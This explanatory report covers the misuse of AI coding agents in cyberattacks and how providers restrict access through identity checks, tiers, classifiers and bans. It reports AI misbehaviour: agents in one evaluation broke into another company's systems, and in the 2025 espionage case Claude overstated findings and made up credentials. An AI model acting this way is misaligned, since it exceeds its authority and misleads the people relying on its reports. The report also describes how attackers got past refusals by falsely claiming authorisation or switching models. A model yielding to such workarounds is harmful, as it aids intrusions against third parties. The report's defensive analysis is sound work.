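# Misuse of AI Coding Agents for Cyberattacks and the Limits of Restricting Access

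## Coding agents, cyberattacks and the points where a provider can step in

A coding agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it write, run and correct code over many steps with little human direction. Software developers use coding agents for tasks such as fixing bugs and updating old programs. Criminals and state-linked groups have also used them to help break into organisations' computer systems. Providers, the companies that develop and run the models, respond largely by controlling access. They check who their customers are, reserve their most capable cyber tools for approved users, screen requests, and close accounts when they find misuse.

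### What a coding agent does

A chatbot answers a message with text and then waits for the next one. If it suggests a fix for a broken program, a person has to copy the fix, run it and report what happened. A coding agent does these steps itself. *How Claude Code works*, the AI company Anthropic's guide to the coding agent it builds around its Claude models, describes a loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. Told to fix a program's failing tests, the agent might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. It uses the result of each step to decide what to do next, and can take dozens of actions this way. The user can interrupt at any point but doesn't have to.

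The model is only one part of a coding agent. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines an agent as a loop that uses a model plus tools, memory and feedback from its environment. It uses "harness" for the software around the model that manages all this. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of teaching slides, splits each step into three layers. The model chooses the next action. The harness checks that choice against its policy and routes it to the right tool. The operating system or an outside service then carries it out, and the output is added to the text the model reads on its next turn.

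The provider runs the model on its own servers, while the harness typically runs on a machine the user controls. The provider receives the user's instructions and whatever output the harness sends back, with more of both arriving on each pass through the loop. It does not see the rest of the user's machine, and it has no direct way to tell who owns a system the agent connects to. The harness often has permission settings that can make the agent ask before it edits a file or runs a command. These settings protect users from the agent's mistakes, but they do little to protect third parties because a user who means harm will approve the agent's requests.

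Misuse means deliberately directing an agent against systems one has no right to enter, whether through a paid account or a stolen one. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) separates this from hijacking, where an attacker takes over an agent that someone else is running, for example by hiding instructions in text the agent will read. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which sets out the safeguards for a new model, also distinguishes malicious users from a model that takes unauthorised actions with no malicious user involved. OpenAI had already had a case of the second kind, in which agents running one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Hijacked and misbehaving agents are serious problems, but they are separate from misuse, and checking a customer's identity does not address them because the customer is not the source of the harm.

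### The stages of an intrusion

Security organisations describe attacks as a series of stages, and they cut the series up differently. NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016), guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, uses four stages. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour, lists fifteen separate goals that an attacker may pursue. Five stages are enough to follow the published cases of AI misuse:

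- **Finding targets.** The attacker gathers information about organisations and looks for weak points in their systems.
- **Getting in.** The attacker uses a weakness or a stolen password to enter a system.
- **Spreading.** From that first foothold, the attacker moves to other machines and accounts in the same organisation.
- **Taking data.** The attacker copies valuable information to somewhere outside the victim's control.
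- **Making money.** The attacker sells the data, or demands payment for not publishing it.

Spies generally stop after the fourth stage because they came for the information. Some attackers want to disrupt or destroy systems and may not take any data. The stages also repeat. According to the NCSC guidance, an attacker is in effect probing for weaknesses, and some attempts fail. A coding agent is well suited to this work because it can try something, read the result and adjust, as readily for an intruder as for a developer with a failing test.

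In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of operations it disrupted, Anthropic considers the risk from AI more pronounced across the whole sequence of stages in an attack than in the production of exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), which commentators often worry about. It says attackers can use AI to work faster across those stages and against more targets, with fewer resources.

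This advantage is usually called uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with AI beyond what the same attacker could do without it. Anthropic looks at it in terms of speed, scale and depth. Uplift is hard to measure because nobody can observe the same attacker running the same campaign without AI, so even careful figures for real cases are estimates.

The baseline also changes over time. In a draft scheme for rating failures of its safeguards, Anthropic imagines a model that finds a particular software flaw from December 2021. Finding it at the time, when (the example assumes) no other tool could, would have helped an attacker a lot. The same behaviour today provides no uplift, since the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. Withholding a capability from attackers therefore helps only for as long as they can't get it somewhere else.

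### Dual use and authorisation

Nearly everything in cybersecurity is dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to look for security flaws in the software behind an online shop. This is responsible maintenance if the shop is hers, but the first part of a crime if it belongs to a stranger and she plans to break in. The software and the flaw are the same in both cases, so a good answer for one purpose is also good for the other, and the only difference is whether she has authorisation.

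The misuse of security tools is older than AI. Companies have long hired penetration testers to attack their systems with permission and show where they are weak, and the NCSC guidance noted in 2016 that criminals were using tools made for those testers. Anthropic says the dividing line for this sort of work depends on context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

Criminal law draws a similar line. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime*, a treaty opened for signature in 2001, requires its parties to outlaw intentional access to a computer system "without right". The treaty's *Explanatory Report* states that this phrase does not cover access the owner has authorised, including for security testing.

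The treaty's drafters considered outlawing only tools made exclusively for crime, but decided that prosecutors would almost never be able to prove a tool had no other purpose. They also rejected covering every tool and letting guilt depend on intent alone. Their compromise covers tools designed or adapted *primarily* for committing an offence, which usually leaves out dual-use tools. A general coding model would presumably be permitted under that test, so liability would depend on what its user did with it.

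In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main US computer crime statute. It also warned that claiming to do research does not by itself protect someone from charges. A person who looks for flaws in order to extort the owners of the devices, for example, is not acting in good faith.

A court can check whether someone had permission to test a system by examining a contract or questioning a witness. This is much harder for a provider, because the code doesn't show who may test it and a user can falsely claim permission. Some requests are easier to judge. Ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays, is far more useful to attackers than to defenders, and Anthropic intends the screening on its Fable 5 model to block requests to develop it. The difficult requests are those that professional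 testers and intruders would both routinely make.

### One request, from sign-up to stored log

Providers use several layers of checks because no single check settles the question. OpenAI lists refusals by the model, screening by separate systems, and later detection and disruption. Anthropic's list is similar but adds access controls. The information available at each layer is easiest to see by following one request, such as a new customer asking a coding agent to find the security flaws in a program.

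A provider can first step in before a customer sends any request, by verifying their identity. This check, also called know-your-customer or KYC, establishes who the customer is from evidence such as a government ID or company records. At this stage the provider can see only documents and the customer's claims, not what the customer will actually ask for. For example, applicants to Daybreak, a programme that gives approved security professionals wider access, tell OpenAI about their organisation and the defensive work they want to do, and approval is not automatic.

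The outcome helps determine the customer's access tier, which sets the models a user gets and how many cyber requests the provider's safeguards refuse. The tier reflects the account's standing, not the task at hand. OpenAI still applies its usage policies and other safeguards to everyone in Daybreak.

If the customer wants to connect software to the model, the provider issues an API key, a secret string that gives the software access and identifies the account to charge. The provider can't tell from the key who is using it, so anyone who steals it gets the access that comes with it. Anthropic has documented attackers using stolen keys.

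Once a request arrives, the model itself may refuse it. Developers train models to turn down certain kinds of work, and a model can take into account the instructions, files and output of earlier steps in the conversation. People try to get past these safeguards with prompts known as jailbreaks. OpenAI ran a set of cyber jailbreak tests on its Astra model, which refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT‑5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse roughly one request in twelve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so information about the account can change how the model responds.

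Refusal training seems to work less well once a model has tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same model working as a chatbot. Some of the evidence it cites dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. OpenAI, for example, found Astra safer than its predecessor with harmful requests in agentic settings. Agents may comply more often because they carry out a harmful project as a long series of small technical tasks, few of which look alarming on their own.

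A safety classifier is an AI system, separate from the model, that reads requests, outputs or the model's internal activity and blocks what looks harmful. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes a two-stage system at Anthropic, in which the first stage screens the model's internal activity for signs of misuse and the second uses a classifier. When the system intervenes, it can block the request or pass it to a less powerful model. A classifier can examine the content of an exchange closely but, like the model, it cannot determine who owns the target.

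Classifiers and refusals are easy to confuse, but a provider can remove one and keep the other. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that some approved defenders can use GPT‑5.6 Sol without the separate classifier screening. The model itself still refuses some requests, such as penetration tests on live systems.

A rate limit caps how much a user or API key can do in a given time. It measures only quantity, so it treats harmful and harmless requests the same.

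By now the provider may have stored a log of the exchange and can begin account monitoring, the review of stored activity across requests and accounts to find misuse that no single request reveals. Monitoring covers more activity than any other check. One search for flaws is weak evidence of misuse, but the evidence is much stronger when someone repeats the search against dozens of unrelated organisations and then sorts other people's customer records. However, monitoring depends on activity that has already happened, and several operations had taken data from their victims before Anthropic disrupted them.

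The last step is to ban the account, based on what the other checks have found. A ban stops further use of the service through that account but does not recover anything the user has already obtained. After a ban, the provider can still use what it learned from the case. Anthropic says that it used its cases to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

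All of this assumes that the request passes through the provider's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them outside the developer's control, which leaves no sign-up to check and no log to review. The downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that further training on a small dataset can break them. The paper also argues that as capabilities spread, restricting individual deployments does little to prevent misuse overall.

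*Regulating AI Agents* is more hopeful about providers. It argues that they have far greater leverage over misuse than the businesses that deploy agents, because providers decide when to release a capability and who gets it. The more sceptical paper partly supports this view, since it accepts that organisations which keep their models behind an API generally release more powerful ones. Providers therefore have the most leverage over capabilities that freely downloadable models lack, and that leverage shrinks as those models catch up.

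## What attackers have used coding agents for

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations in several countries. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. It believes the campaign was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention.

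The operators began by entering a target. Software they had built then split the work into small technical tasks and gave these to several copies of Claude, which worked on different victims at the same time. The agents mapped each target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, they collected passwords and other credentials, worked out which systems each one gave access to, and sorted the stolen data by its likely intelligence value. They also kept written records so the operators could resume a campaign after a break or hand it to a colleague. The group wrote little malware. It relied mostly on freely available programs made for penetration testers, and its own software mainly connected these to the model.

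Human operators still made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, authorised the use of stolen credentials inside a network, and decided which data to take. These decisions took little time. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the agent spent one to four hours finding a flaw and using it to break in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In another, the agent spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, while the operator spent five to twenty minutes.

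Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the campaign's tactical work. It inferred this from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity, but it doesn't explain what counts as a unit of work. At the peak the agents made several requests per second, too fast for people to have been typing the commands, so the figure is good evidence of automation. It is much weaker evidence of how much skill the agents supplied, because whichever party acts in small, quick steps will account for most of any count of actions. An ordinary scanning program, for example, performs nearly all the actions in a scan without doing most of the thinking.

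Claude also frequently overstated its findings to its operators and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic in 2025 regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic gave no error rate, so it is hard to say how much of the time saved was spent on checking.

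Some outside security researchers doubted the account. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told the news site Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Others pointed out that the attackers had used well-known methods, or complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to check whether the same intruder has been in their systems.

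The missing indicators were the most serious problem. Anthropic also named no victims, so outsiders had almost nothing to check. Anthropic largely concedes the point about familiar methods. Tentler's objection was about what the models would do for an attacker, and people with no connection to Anthropic found evidence on that question the following year.

### Logs that attackers left behind

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, analyses more than 1,000 coding-agent sessions from a server that an attacker had broken into and was using to attack other organisations. The attacker ran Claude Code and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI's Codex agent directly on the server, so it held the full session logs, including the attacker's instructions, the tools the agents used and the models' written reasoning. The server's owner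 discovered the intrusion, copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine, and passed the files to the security researchers at OALABS. The files documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

The attacker often gave only short, vague instructions, and Claude worked out the details. It researched the services a company had exposed to the internet, identified possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them, checked that the access worked and collected data. After each success, it drafted a report that explained how it had got in and estimated how many dollars the stolen data might bring. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* quotes researchers who judged that the attacker did not need to be an expert, because the agent did much of the technical work that the attacker seemed unable to do.

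In this case and most other published ones, attackers got past most refusals by falsely claiming to be authorised. The researchers counted only ten policy blocks across all the sessions, nine from Claude and one from Codex. Most came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data, which a penetration tester does not normally need to know. Even then, the attacker eventually got a list of options that included extortion and selling access. The logs contain no sign that any of these plans earned money.

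Ten blocks in 1,000 sessions is not a 1% refusal rate for harmful requests, because a session can contain many such requests or none. The models were also at least one generation behind the best available when OALABS wrote. Still, the logs resolve much of Tentler's objection. An attacker with no obvious special talent got two companies' models to do this work, and the researchers could read how it happened instead of relying on a provider's summary.

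Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the network equipment maker Cisco, examined a wider range of users in *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026. The paper uses prompt logs and other files that people had accidentally exposed online while working with coding agents from several providers. It describes about ten cases in detail, but Talos doesn't say how many logs or people are in its collection, so the cases illustrate what can happen without showing how often it does. They aren't all criminal. One user who kept careful lists of permitted targets and saved evidence for more than 40 findings appeared to be a legitimate researcher working for rewards.

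Talos concluded that a person's existing skill largely determines how much they can achieve with AI. One novice, who already seemed to control nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions, asked an agent to build software that could use such devices to flood websites with traffic until they failed. The agent produced a basic version but resisted further requests as the real purpose became clear, and the novice couldn't fix the program without it. Another user, whom Talos rates as a junior-to-intermediate security practitioner, had an agent test passwords against a website. The surviving log records about 1.9 million attempts and no successful login.

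More capable operators got much further. One group built a framework of more than a dozen specialised agents, each handling a narrow part of an intrusion. The framework could run unattended from gathering information about a victim to maintaining access to its systems. Talos found evidence of a series of successful compromises, mainly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign of the models refusing requests.

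A French-speaking operator fell somewhere between the two. Talos judged this person reasonably competent at running intrusions but weaker at writing software. The operator used an agent to help turn public research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing credentials. The code was poor in places, with mislabelled flaws and features that didn't work as advertised. The target list had 9,180 hosts, and the recovered output came from 54 of them, about 0.6%. An automated attack can produce dozens of victims even if it fails against almost every target.

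According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the novices in the Talos study struggled to get beyond making the tools for an attack, whereas the low-skilled attacker in the OALABS case got into 14 companies. These findings seem to conflict, perhaps partly because the two groups of researchers were judging different things. An agent can quickly find out whether a password works or a piece of code runs, and it can keep trying until one does, but it gets no such immediate feedback on whether a victim will pay or whether its user has been careless. The OALABS attacker left no trace of any income and made mistakes that exposed the whole operation. Anthropic has since written that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The logs support this better for getting into systems than for running a successful criminal business.

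The Talos logs also show models that kept refusing, at least for a while. In one operation, a model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation and declined to help with a fake form for collecting credentials. The same operator got help with active attacks in other sessions. After repeated refusals, another attacker switched to a model without such safeguards and made quick progress.

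### Spies and extortionists in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations from December 2025 to August 2026, including some by two espionage groups. Anthropic links the first group to Russia and says this attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a name security companies use for a Russian state hacking group. The group's planning, reconnaissance and live operations covered more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. These organisations included ministries, embassies, defence bodies, think tanks and companies in the military drone supply chain.

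This group used AI at every stage. Agents researched targets, set up the infrastructure for phishing (messages that trick people into giving up access), ran commands on victims' systems and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. They also watched for security products that had begun to detect the group's malware, then modified and rebuilt it until detection stopped. Defenders have traditionally slowed attackers by publishing new detections, which force the attackers to spend time on new tools. Anthropic warns that capable groups could now, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders can respond.

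The group copied mail records from at least eight organisations and stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa. Anthropic says a human made each targeting decision, although scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage with no one involved.

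The second group consisted of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates at a Chinese university. They had some experience, since one had already interned at a security company. Anthropic calls their work espionage and says that some of what they gathered matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not say that a government directed them. They targeted roughly 50 organisations in fields such as education, energy, healthcare and finance, as well as several governments. Anthropic describes far fewer successful intrusions. The group took student data from an education-technology company, reached a retailer's production systems, and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency.

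A lead agent divided the work among many other agents running in parallel, and saved records let each session continue from the last. Some of the research continued while the operators were away. Agents examined a major security product and found several previously unknown flaws, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. Another workflow produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a single month. The operators stepped in when a workflow gained access to a system. Anthropic says they ran automated work against targets around the world but concentrated their hands-on work on victims inside China.

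The criminals in the same report used much the same methods and differed mainly in their goals. Several were suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software company and used that access to steal data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate also collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in roughly 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work.

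One politically motivated person, working for a month with stolen API keys, tracked 42 targets linked to European politics and broke into at least 14. They also built a database of people connected to a political movement, searchable by name. A project of this size would once have needed a team. Anthropic considers it one of the clearest cases it has seen of AI-assisted software engineering used for a mass attack on privacy.

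### Reports from victims and governments

Until the autumn of 2026, most of the detailed evidence came from AI companies and security researchers. Victims and national agencies then began to report their own cases, usually with less detail about the AI. In September, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) described a financially motivated attacker whose agents obtained thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

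The European Commission noticed the first signs of an attack on 22 October. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attackers used a publicly available AI tool and that the incident disrupted the Commission's personnel systems for more than ten days, affecting payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements. Both this article and *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) reported that the Commission took several applications offline as a precaution, so part of the disruption may have come from the response. Investigators found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand.

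In late November, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026), four of the five succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, though none caused major disruption. Nobody has identified the attackers. These cases don't measure how often such attacks succeed in general, because the victims reported them voluntarily and a company can't report a failed attempt it never noticed. The same week, Italy's national incident response team said it had directly observed cases in which agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours.

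India's national cybersecurity agency warned of attacks in which intruders abused trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). In December, the AI company Perplexity reported blocking an autonomous agent trying to obtain its cloud credentials. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) also reports that related attacks obtained such credentials at two other companies.

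On 24 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said attacks had become cheaper largely because of widely available hacking frameworks, which attackers combined with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. These frameworks do the job of a coding agent's harness, and many were originally made for authorised testing. An attacker who pairs one with an open-weight model needs no account with an AI provider.

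Three weeks earlier, officials were pointing to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. One possible explanation is that more attackers are using AI, but mostly against old weaknesses, and have not yet made much use of the new flaws.

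### Familiar attacks, run faster and in parallel

In nearly all these cases, attackers used methods that would have been recognisable ten years ago, including stolen credentials, phishing, exposed services and unpatched flaws. Anthropic says that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely novel technique, and the NCSC says that none of the weaknesses exploited in the attacks it has seen were entirely novel. The group with the undergraduates is a partial exception because it found previously unknown flaws. Searching for such flaws is an old practice, but the agents added the ability to do it around the clock.

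The larger change is that attacks are faster and take less skilled labour. In one breach in Anthropic's report, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud environment in about three hours. Individual operators handled dozens of victims at once. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), NCSC judges that AI is highly likely to keep increasing the speed, scale and efficiency with which hostile actors pursue their goals, but unlikely to change those goals. Smaller organisations also become worth attacking when an attack no longer takes days of a skilled person's time.

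Current agent frameworks give attackers speed, but the NCSC found that they make a lot of noise and are easy to detect. It warned that future ones might be stealthier. It also believes that standard security practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen. Removing forgotten keys and protecting exposed services works as well against an agent as against a person. Organisations have less time to do this, however, because an agent can find in minutes a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

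People have generally continued to choose whom to attack, review what the agents bring back and collect any proceeds. In mass campaigns, choosing targets can mean only setting a broad criterion. The French-speaking operator in the Talos study seems to have selected victims simply because they were online and appeared to run a certain kind of software, and the agent's tools worked through the list. Some operations need even less supervision. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) described a framework that exploited already patched flaws without human input.

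According to Anthropic, several of the most serious compromises in its report came from operations in which a human directed every step, so more autonomy does not necessarily mean more harm. An agent running alone can reach more victims for less money, but the damage to each victim depends on what the attacker gains access to and does with it.

### How far the cases can be trusted

A provider can see what its customers ask its own models to do, often in great detail, but it can't see what an attacker does after switching to another company's model or an open-weight one. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could see only how Claude was used, but suggested that the campaign probably reflected behaviour across all leading models. The OALABS and Talos logs later gave that suggestion some support, but they cover a small number of cases, and neither group of researchers could observe attackers who kept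 their files private.

Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the ones in its September report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so they don't show what the average malicious user does. A provider may want to look vigilant, and a security company may want to sell protection against the threat it describes. These motives don't make a case false, but they affect which cases become public and how dramatic the headlines are.

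The known cases also overrepresent attackers who were caught or careless. OALABS obtained its logs because an attacker left them on somebody else's server, and Talos depended on similar mistakes. Skilled attackers who clean up after themselves are probably missing, as are many people who tried to use an agent for crime, failed and gave up. Leaving out the first group makes AI-assisted attackers look less capable than they are, while leaving out the second makes AI look more useful to attackers than it is, so the direction of the overall bias is hard to tell. Published accounts also often leave unclear how long a provider took to notice a case.

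Even complete logs don't always show what the AI contributed. Talos found one attacker who had secretly installed cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's computers and also used AI across a wider set of servers. The recovered conversations did not connect the AI to creating or deploying the mining tools, although it would have been easy to count the operation as AI-built. Even when an agent clearly did the work, only controlled measurements can begin to show how much it added to what the attacker could have done without it.

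Most of the headline numbers count organisations that were targeted, whether or not they were breached. The 2025 espionage campaign had about 30 targets and a handful of confirmed intrusions. The figures for the two later espionage groups, more than 20 and roughly 50 organisations, also include every target. The 14 companies in the OALABS case were actually breached, so that smaller figure is better evidence of actual harm.

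*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of attacks in which somebody reported or credibly suspected the use of AI, listed 289 attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026, including 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. The share in which AI reportedly carried out attack work itself, rather than assisting a person, rose from none in 2024 to 16% in 2025 and 45% in 2026, which fits other evidence that agents are doing more. However, the database counts published reports, so growing attention from journalists and investigators would raise the total even if the number of attacks stayed level. It also includes frauds that use faked voices and video, which have little to do with coding agents.

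Its compilers graded the evidence for AI use as confirmed in 146 of the 289 entries. Only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers. The model isn't named in 170 entries, so outsiders can't tell which provider, if any, could have stopped the attack.

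## How identity checks and access tiers work

### Why providers look at who is asking

Providers can't tell from the wording of a dual-use request whether a defender or an attacker sent it. Refusing all such requests would also block defenders, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm had hindered good-faith security work. Providers therefore treat the customer's identity as evidence of purpose.

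As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 customers ask for a working exploit and 100 of them are attackers. If the requests look alike, the provider can only assume that each has a 1% chance of coming from an attacker. If an identity check then turns away 90 of the attackers and, by mistake, 990 of the 9,900 honest customers, 10 attackers remain among 8,920 approved customers, or about 0.1%. The provider can now justify refusing fewer requests from approved customers, even though it has learned nothing new about the requests themselves.

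However, the ten attackers who passed the check now have a model that refuses less, and they can do more harm with each further safeguard the provider removes. This is a good reason to have several access tiers and to ask for stronger evidence before removing more safeguards. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) similarly argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. Verification also makes customers accountable, because a provider can bar a registered company or give its name to the police, whereas an anonymous customer may be able to open another account the next day.

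A trusted-access programme gives verified security professionals access to a provider's higher tiers. Members may get the generally available models with fewer refusals, or a model restricted to approved users. Other customers use the generally available models with the standard safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had such programmes by the autumn of 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), this approach gives AI companies a say in which defenders get the most advanced tools.

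### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026 with GPT‑5.3‑Codex, then its most capable model for cybersecurity. Individuals who passed an automated identity check faced fewer obstacles in security work. Researchers and teams that needed more permissive access could express interest in a separate, invitation-only scheme. Both groups still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibited stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission.

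In April OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added more tiers. Customers in the highest tiers could get GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of GPT‑5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and has extra skills, such as analysing a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI said it wanted to rely on objective criteria and automated checks because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." Even so, it first gave the model to a limited group of security vendors, organisations and researchers that it had vetted. It also gave access to the American and British governments' AI testing bodies so that they could evaluate the model's capabilities and safeguards.

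Restricted models are not necessarily more capable. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained the first preview of GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT‑5.5 on every security test. OpenAI then offered three levels of access: GPT‑5.5 with standard safeguards, the same model with fewer refusals for verified defenders, and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber for specialised work such as penetration testing. The safeguards for verified defenders still blocked credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems.

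OpenAI reorganised the programme in August under the name Daybreak, with two tiers called Blue and Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates on the leading models. For most of them, OpenAI offered Blue, which removed the separate screening from GPT‑5.6 Sol. Red added GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less and do better at certain specialised tasks.

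OpenAI measured the difference with an internal set of advanced requests, such as getting around login checks and combining several exploits into one attack. GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them under standard access and 2.0% under Blue. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, under Red, completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for the earlier GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. For this kind of work, nearly all the change came between Blue and Red. The test is a poor measure of Blue's value for everyday defence, because OpenAI built it from the requests that a general model is most likely to refuse. It also measured only how often the models responded, not how good their answers were.

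### What Daybreak offers now

OpenAI has since released stronger models, and the differences between the tiers are now less clear. With standard access, any customer can use general models up to and including Astra for tasks such as reviewing code and fixing flaws. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna and several older models. OpenAI intends it for work such as analysing malware, responding to incidents and checking that a fix works. But Blue members get the same safeguards as everyone else on Astra and the newer GPT‑6.2 models.

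Daybreak Red reduces refusals on those newer models as well, and it includes GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. Its members can use the models for authorised penetration testing and for developing exploits. When OpenAI delayed Astra's release, Axios reported that the model had reached critical hacking abilities in safety testing. That is probably why OpenAI has been slower to relax Astra's safeguards. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

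GPT‑6 Cyber, released on 5 November, requires another approval in addition to Red. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates the model's cyber capabilities as Critical on its own risk scale, one level above GPT‑5.6‑Cyber's rating of High. OpenAI first gave access to a select group of Red customers and says it will extend access to the rest.

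Individuals can apply only for Blue. In August, OpenAI described both tiers as available to approved individuals, but it now limits Red to organisations, though some individuals have access as an exception. Individual applicants must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, secure their account with a hardware key and pass an identity check.

Besides their planned work, organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and the account they will use, and supply any information OpenAI needs to verify them. OpenAI weighs this evidence against the risks and considers how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval. Red requires stronger verification than Blue, but OpenAI's public help page doesn't list the documents that would meet the Red requirement.

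After approval, the organisation's administrator still has to turn Daybreak on for particular people or projects, and users then have to enable it for the request they are making. In the Codex app, for example, the switch is off by default. An employee with access to Red can do ordinary programming under the standard safeguards and lift them only for a penetration test.

Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They may not resell their access, build it into a product or pass it on to outside users. These rules matter because OpenAI has checked the member but not the member's customers. A security company that wants to put the models into products for its clients must use a separate partner scheme, which OpenAI expanded in August (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

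### Fable, Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at finding software flaws for general release. It initially offered the model to about 50 organisations through an invitation-only scheme called Project Glasswing, to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available or reached attackers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the organisations found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about two months.

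In June Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose them mostly by how much damage an attack on their software could cause. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test differed from the one OpenAI applied to individuals. An honest researcher could prove her identity and still not qualify, because too few people depended on her software.

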